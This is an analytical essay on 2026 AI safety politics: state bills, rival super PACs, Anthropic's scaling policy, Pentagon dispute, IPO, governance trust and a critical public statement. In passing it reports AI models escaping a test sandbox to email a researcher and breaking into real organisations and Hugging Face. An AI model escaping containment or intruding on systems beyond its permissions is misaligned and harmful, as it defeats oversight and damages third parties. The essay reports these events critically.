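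The 1,224 signers also disagreed about what they wanted, and they should not all be counted as opponents of acceleration. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Schulman would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Another OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping" and promised his accelerationist followers that he would fight a permanent pause. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive.

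Soares thought the letter decent by the standards of 2024, but far too soft. He objected to its opening, which presents a dramatically better future as possible but not guaranteed. He said that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, nobody would begin by praising its effect on commuting. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would be much use against a system rapidly improving itself. Zvi would have preferred the letter to include a sentence about the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. But he thinks many of the signatories would not have signed if it had used the word "stop", and that leaving the word out was right.

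According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that "all of them should be treated the same way by the law". He doesn't think interpretability research or testing can replace a shutdown. The treaty he proposes would let companies keep using existing models but end the development of new ones, which safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are there to make safe.

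People who stay at AI companies defend that choice by arguing that a company can't stop alone without giving a rival the lead, a dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as common ground among industry leaders. They also argue that the companies need them, so managers have to listen to them. Zvi thinks these employees' influence will shrink, presumably because AI will be able to do more of their work.

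### State laws

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the safetywashing paper, co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047, according to a State Senate press release. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping to draft it and campaigning for it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. The bill would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic dangers and protected employees who reported problems.

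Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, supported the bill. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against it, according to Michigan Public (2024). They argued that it would slow AI development and hold back start-ups. Few start-ups spend $100 million training one model, so the direct burden on them would have been small. The opponents' better argument was that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly. Many build on open-weight models from companies like Meta, which might stop publishing these models if held responsible for what other people did with them.

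Both the industry and Democrats were divided over SB 1047. Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports. Nancy Pelosi was among several members of Congress who opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but objected to regulating models based on their size and cost regardless of how people used them.

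Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53. Encode AI, which later helped organise the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, co-sponsored it. Large developers must now publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, explain which safety standards they follow and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. It was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI, and it is much less strict than the bill Newsom had vetoed. OpenAI, which had opposed the earlier bill, mainly asked for a way to comply by following federal or European rules instead.

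New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, lost some of its force in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version omits the ban and takes effect in January 2027.

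The industry's allies also tried to stop states from passing any such laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Safety groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI campaigned against the moratorium, along with child-safety groups and many state officials, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. California has continued to legislate, and on 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

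Safety advocates have won laws that make companies disclose what they are doing, but most of the provisions that could have delayed a model failed. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a plan and reporting what goes wrong, which might take a small team a few months. That is unlikely to change when advanced AI arrives, though the disclosures could still matter if they persuade legislators to require more.

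### Rival money in the 2026 elections

Bores ran for Congress in 2026, and the contest became the main battle between two networks of super PACs. (A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates.) Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that would override state laws, while Public First wants stricter rules. Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

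| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, other safety donors |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

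Bores lost his Democratic primary in June, although his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. An analysis in The Intercept put spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly below the total in the table. This was 42% of the two networks' primary spending, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

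Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, but its many candidates in safe seats inflated that figure. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the same effect for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI networks mostly stayed out of close contests in November, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to the Intercept analysis.

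Leading the Future's allies did badly when they entered difficult races. In the general election, they spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026). Leading the Future's Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 on losing candidates in Montana and North Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. In Florida, the Republican arm spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

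Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Its co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But several Republicans it backed lost, and the Democrats who won were part of a national wave. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Many were angry about data centres, which have little to do with the safety community's main fears. The safety donors' money probably mattered less than this change in opinion.

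Passing a federal law will also be harder than winning seats. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group trying to block a bill needs fewer allies than one trying to pass it, so even backing incumbents in safe seats can be worth the money if it gets them to listen.

Because Anthropic and its chief executive helped fund Public First, the contest was partly between rich people at two competing AI companies. NDTV Profit notes that both networks strongly promote AI. No well-funded participant in the race was asking for the kind of halt Yudkowsky wants.

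The Bores campaign did cost Leading the Future a large donation. Brockman had already given the network $25 million and planned to give the same again. After Bores lost, OpenAI's own employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew the second gift, which would have been nearly half of what the network spent. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The employees' protest is some of the best evidence that people inside AI companies can restrain them, although the protesters may not all have been worried about extinction.

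### Giving up shares

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, as Vox reported that May. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the agreement, so he probably didn't lose his shares.

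He couldn't have known that when he refused. He accepted a large risk to remain free to criticise OpenAI, which is hard to explain as a way of promoting the company. His decision also allowed other former employees to speak without endangering their savings.

The wealth Jacob Coxon gave up was less certain. He says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees there have to stay for six before they own any shares. If he had wanted to profit from a rising share price, he could have waited two more months and published the same warning. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably collected their shares first.

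Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might suggest a motive to hurt a competitor, but he criticized both companies and told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. His concern was what the pressure to race would do in future. He also called on his former colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

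These two cases are good evidence that the men meant what they said, but such cases are unusual. Most safety-minded employees of AI companies have stayed, and their shares become more valuable as the companies grow. Someone who stays may honestly believe that she does more good inside, but her conduct can't prove it as Kokotajlo's did, because she also benefits financially from staying.

### Why spend so much against an ally?

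It would be odd for Andreessen's firm to pay for a campaign against safety advocates if those advocates had been helping accelerationists. Investors who spend money to defeat a law presumably expect the law to cost them something. This supports the defenders, but less than readers might assume from the $54 million.

Much of that money wasn't aimed at the safety community. Leading the Future opposes state regulation of AI in general, including laws like Colorado's, which mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring. It also spread its money among friendly candidates with little record on AI. Its clearest spending against an ally of the safety community was the $8 million it used against Bores, about 15% of its total.

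The $54 million was also a small sum for the donors. OpenAI alone was reportedly trying to raise $30 billion that autumn, more than 500 times as much. Suppose the donors thought their money would lower the chance of a strict law by five percentage points. The campaign would then be worth the money if the law would cost them at least about $1.1 billion, which isn't much for investors in this industry. So the spending shows that they took the threat of regulation seriously, but not that they expected regulation to slow AI much.

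An investor can oppose safety campaigners and still profit from safety research. Brockman's company, OpenAI, had already benefited from RLHF when he gave $25 million to a network that opposes safety laws. This is consistent, because a law could delay OpenAI's next model even if its supporters share the fears of the people who developed RLHF. His donation is good evidence of what he expected from the laws, but it is no evidence of how much the research had already helped him.

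## Anthropic as a safety company in the race

Anthropic helped pay for the campaign for stricter AI laws while selling some of the most capable models in the world. Its leaders think both activities reduce the danger. Its founders wanted frontier models to study, and they also believed that if a company at the frontier was visibly careful and still succeeded, its competitors would come under pressure to copy it. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

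The pressure could come from researchers, customers and legislators. A researcher with two job offers may ask why one company tests whether its models can help people build weapons and the other doesn't, and a bank may ask the same before it signs a contract. A legislator can write the careful company's practice into law, since the industry can hardly claim that it's impossible when one company already does it. A small institute with the same rules would have much less influence, because nobody would know whether a company could follow them and still compete.

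Critics such as Liron Shapira instead expect Anthropic's example to make building AI look acceptable. Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thinks Anthropic is well placed to handle the safety problem, but Albergotti quotes Miles as saying that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence.

### What would count for or against it

A careful company can reduce the danger by winning the race and handling the most powerful systems better than another winner would, or by making its rivals more careful. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that without Anthropic the winner would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of winning, and its own risk would be 10%, but its entry speeds up the race and leaves everyone less time to prepare. That adds 3 percentage points to every company's risk, bringing it to 13% for Anthropic and 23% for its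 rivals. The overall risk is then 20.5%, slightly higher than without Anthropic, so in this example its entry reduces the danger only if it also makes its rivals more careful.

If the rivals ignore its example, the total risk is 0.25 × 13% + 0.75 × 23%, or 20.5%, and the world would have been slightly safer without Anthropic. If they copy enough of its precautions to cut their own risk by 2 points, the total falls to 19%. (Anthropic could also manage without imitators if it were much more careful than the rest. With a risk of 5% instead of 10%, the total would be 19.25% even if nobody copied it.)

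Nobody knows the real numbers, but the record can show whether rivals copy Anthropic. Publishing a similar document is weak evidence that they do, because a company gives up very little by publishing one. It would be much better evidence if a rival accepted a delay or turned down a contract because Anthropic had done so first. The theory would be in doubt if Anthropic dropped its standards when keeping them required large sacrifices, or if it started copying its rivals' looser ones.

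### The policy that others copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to test a model for the next level whenever the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold. If a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need matching safeguards before releasing it. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic might therefore have to pause its development while its competitors carried on.

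OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish policies of this kind. California's Senate Bill 53 has since required large developers to publish something similar.

That sequence fits the theory well, though Anthropic wasn't the only influence. The testing organisation now called METR had helped develop the idea and recommended it to the whole industry. The British government also asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI would probably have published something even without Anthropic, perhaps later and in vaguer terms.

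The policies did change how companies acted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. The safeguards took real work, but both companies still released their products.

### The pledge to pause alone

Anthropic dropped the promise to stop alone from the new version of its RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Exame, the company now promises to consider a delay if it is ahead in the race and thinks continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

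Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that the change wasn't a U-turn. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the company had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary failures of today's chatbots, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

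Kaplan's side has a point. A company can always rewrite its own rules, so a promise it would abandon under pressure was never worth much, and it is better to know that the company would abandon it. The risk reports are also new. But any company in a race can make the same argument for the change, and Anthropic's theory was supposed to be an answer to that argument. If three companies are within a few months of each other, each can truthfully deny having a clear lead, and then none of them has to consider stopping. A promise to match competitors also sets no minimum level of safety, because Anthropic and OpenAI could both keep it whether they each did six months of testing or none.

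OpenAI loosened its rules first, in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic had an exception based on much the same reasoning. Whether or not Anthropic was copying OpenAI, the change is hard to describe as a race to the top.

### The Pentagon's demand

In the same week, Anthropic refused to remove two limits on the military's use of Claude, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had wanted both removed. After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop doing business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon named it a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suspected agents of foreign adversaries. *A Safe Harbour for Responsible AI* (2026), an anonymous appeal for Europe to take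 the company in, gives this account and quotes Anthropic's reply: "No amount of intimidation or punishment will change our position." Anthropic sued, and The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that the legal battle was still going on in November.

The refusal also had commercial benefits. Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, a blog post by a disappointed customer, reports that Claude became the most popular app in Apple's store and that the number of people uninstalling ChatGPT jumped by 295%. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on these benefits, and losing the whole federal government as a customer is a major setback, so the episode is good evidence that its principles aren't only marketing.

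The episode is less useful as evidence for the theory. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the ban. Sam Altman said the contract limited the same two uses, which would mean OpenAI had copied Anthropic if the limits were as strict as Anthropic's. But OpenAI also gained military business just as Anthropic was losing it, as a sceptic about going first would expect.

Anthropic hadn't refused military work in general, either. Tech Trenches reports that American forces used Claude, through Palantir's software, to analyse intelligence and simulate battles in the operation against Iran that began on 28 February. Limiting how an army uses Claude also doesn't delay the development of the next model. So although the dispute is evidence of Anthropic's willingness to lose money for a principle, it is little evidence of whether the company would slow down.

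### Holding back in 2026

Anthropic did hold back a product that April. It first offered Mythos, a model that can find software flaws, to 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) recount that the model had broken out of a closed test environment and emailed a researcher. They praise the warning and think more than one rival would have released the model without one, but they object that Anthropic invited no trade union, civil-society group or AI watchdog.

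OpenAI similarly restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra in September. This may be the best example so far of a rival taking the same expensive precaution after Anthropic did. However, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so it probably didn't need Anthropic's example to see the danger.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Huamani (2026).

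These pauses show that Anthropic will interrupt some work to repair a fault, but they were short and left most of its business alone, so they don't show that it will let a rival get ahead. Anthropic published the post on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. According to a *Financial Times* report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it also didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

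### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic had been calling for a collective slowdown for some months when it announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock-market listing (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later, it published an account of how fast its models were improving and urged an industry-wide pause (Fortune, 2026). By then, its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, because Claude wrote most of it.

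Many of its staff wanted something similar. The July letter on slowing automated research received 1,134 signatures on its first day, 533 of them (47%) from Anthropic employees, according to a copy of the list preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic has fewer employees than Google has in AI alone.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

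This episode supports the theory better than any other. Anthropic made a promise that requires it to give up some secrecy and convenience, and its closest rival quickly made the same one. Still, a company that lets evaluators in doesn't have to obey them, and Altman had his own reasons to reassure people after a summer of accidents.

Anthropic will carry out the other parts of the plan only if other companies do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic later made public, thezvi concludes that the company won't pace itself unless the whole industry does. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Sonnet 5.5 before the end of the month. This is consistent with what Amodei wrote, since a company can support limits on the whole industry's pace without first limiting its own. But the race to the top depends on some company acting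 first, and Anthropic has decided to wait for the others on the question that matters most for the speed of AI.

### Laws it supported and laws it resisted

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit whose researchers wrote the safetywashing paper, accuses Anthropic of resisting three bills that would have restricted it: California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act. It also alleges that the company privately favoured letting federal rules override state ones. Exame finds the record more mixed. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but didn't formally endorse it, and a year later it publicly supported SB 53. CAIS replies that the company supports rules it can already follow and resists those that would limit its plans.

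That is a fair description of SB 53, and it may also fit a more recent case. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic was apparently on the stricter side, and it has promised to admit outside evaluators anyway. But a company might follow a rule voluntarily and then ask legislators to impose it on everyone either because it sincerely wants its practices to spread or because it wants to burden its rivals.

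The bill that leaked in October 2026 is harder to explain as standard-setting. Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly pitching its own draft of a federal safety law. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill from that summer. Anthropic's draft would have overridden more state law and required more transparency, but it gave the government weaker enforcement powers. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company was on the defensive.

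Charlie Bullock, who also studies AI law, was kinder. He thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as giving auditors a continuing role and more access to information. It was much weaker on the government's power to write detailed rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. Bullock pointed out that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had good reason not to trust the president, who had banned its products in February.

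thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints, with objections, a long reply about the company's draft bill from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the company wants Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. The draft left states in charge of matters such as child protection and whistleblowers, and Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The company also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support.

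The role the draft gives the courts is a defensible choice between two dangers, since a court that can protect a careful company from a vindictive president can also protect a reckless company from a cautious regulator. The broad override of state laws is harder to defend, because in return the country would have got a weaker federal law than one already before Congress. The override is also a goal of Leading the Future, the super PAC that Anthropic's allies were fighting in the elections.

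### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion at a value of about $1.5 trillion, Mint reports, in the largest initial public offering ever. Three years earlier it was worth $4.1 billion, according to Vox, and it promised investors models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" in a pitch that was leaked.

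Anthropic's prospectus describes a business that depends on acceleration. Anthropic says that each version of Claude helps build the next in a "virtuous cycle", and that Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September. thezvi reads the core plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. thezvi also found that the prospectus mentions the risk of extinction only briefly and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. A prospectus is fairly good evidence of what a company intends, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

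Anthropic's cloud computing contracts probably discourage a long pause in training new models more than any shareholder could. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion, but it has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If Anthropic stopped training new models, it could keep selling the old ones and use spare chips for safety research, but it would still owe the money if customers left for a better model elsewhere.

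The new shareholders have little formal power. The prospectus divides ownership and votes among five kinds of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
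| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the people its conduct affects. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve that mission. An investor who bought shares after this warning would have trouble suing over a delayed model.

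Investors can still influence the company by selling their shares. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise another $50 billion by selling a stake of about 3%. If its value fell to $500 billion, it would have to sell about 10%, and the founders and staff who hold shares would be much poorer. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million ordinary shares for Dario Amodei, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 a share that the press reported. He and the other founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave Amodei with around $4 billion, so he has both a charitable and a selfish reason to care about the share price.

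### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main protection against this kind of pressure. The company designed it in 2023 so that people with no financial interest in Anthropic would choose most of the board. Trustees receive modest pay and no shares, and they pick their own successors. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who had led the work on RLHF, and several people from effective altruist charities. Vox described the trust as a hoped-for "kill switch" against dangerous AI.

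Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model that had failed its safety tests, and the trustees objected. They couldn't forbid the release or dismiss him. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in December 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trustees couldn't dismiss him, and the prospectus doesn't give them that power either. But they could replace the directors they had elected. The new majority could then order the company to wait or replace Amodei, as boards normally can.

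Whether that would work depends on the staff. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. In 2023, OpenAI's board couldn't dismiss a popular chief executive because his employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote as well as the power to leave. So the trust can do a lot against outside investors, who can't remove its directors, but it can restrain the founders only if enough of the staff take its side. They might, given how many of them signed the July letter.

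The people now in charge also matter. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, lists the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official as the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Neither made his name in AI safety, though both may be excellent directors. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

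### The "MisAnthropic" statement

On 18 November, the day before the listing, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on Anthropic's reputation. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signers say Anthropic uses its safety image to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

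Anthropic's own prospectus strongly supports the charge about racing. Anthropic did drop its pledge to pause alone, but not "quietly", since it published the new policy and its chief science officer defended it in a national magazine. "Self-serving" describes the leaked bill better than it describes SB 53. The statement offers no test of Anthropic's models and no comparison with those of OpenAI, Google or xAI, so a reader could accept every claim in it and still think the other companies are worse. The signers answer that only Anthropic benefits from presenting itself as the safe company.

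At least 80 people had signed by the first day, and more than 1,000 had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its newsletter *AISN #86*. Many want AI stopped or slowed, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI and the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI. But Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, also signed, as did George Hotz, another entrepreneur who wants faster progress. So did Émile Torres, who regards Verdon and Soares as members of the same dangerous family, and Geoffrey Irving, whose team got RLHF working on language models. CAIS, the organiser, called the signatories a "rare coalition" in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, admits that they disagree about almost everything else.

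Their reasons must differ a good deal. Soares objects to the race itself. Verdon doesn't object to speed, so he presumably objects to one company's "attempt to amass power" and to the regulation it asks for. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* describes the statement as a dispute between "doomers" who trust Anthropic and those who want everything shut down, which leaves out Verdon and Hotz.

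Some signers also have something to gain. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. When xAI introduced its team in 2023, it named Hendrycks as an adviser. Joseph Jacks invests in open-source software companies, whose products compete with closed models. Mary Rasenberger leads the Authors Guild, which has fought AI companies over their use of books. Phil Aroneanu heads Irreplaceable, one of four groups that had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX six days earlier over the danger of losing control of AI. These interests don't make the statement false, and most of the signers, such as the mathematician Peter Scholze, have no obvious stake in it.

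Other people may have declined to sign because of their own interests. According to Exame, Hendrycks told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding. The researcher Nathan Lambert, however, declined because he thought the text was too strong. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder". This is a large exaggeration, since Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were funding the field before Anthropic existed. The worry about future funding is more reasonable. At $83 a share, 80% of the seven founders' ordinary shares would be worth about $113 billion, far more than anyone has given to AI safety, and a group that hopes to receive some of it has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

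The day after the statement appeared, Soares, posting as So8res (2026), explained his own objection in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He thinks Amodei falls short of this duty. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. Soares's standard is demanding, but it follows from Anthropic's own theory that a safety company at the frontier is useful because people listen to it.

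Anthropic didn't immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. A week later Amodei published a long post on a related complaint. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had criticised the idea of handing society over to AI. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will to machines, according to *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând la liberul*, an AFP report carried by Antena 3. He also conceded that recursive self-improvement might need to be limited and that it wouldn't be safe to leave Claude to do it alone. He didn't specify what limits he would set.
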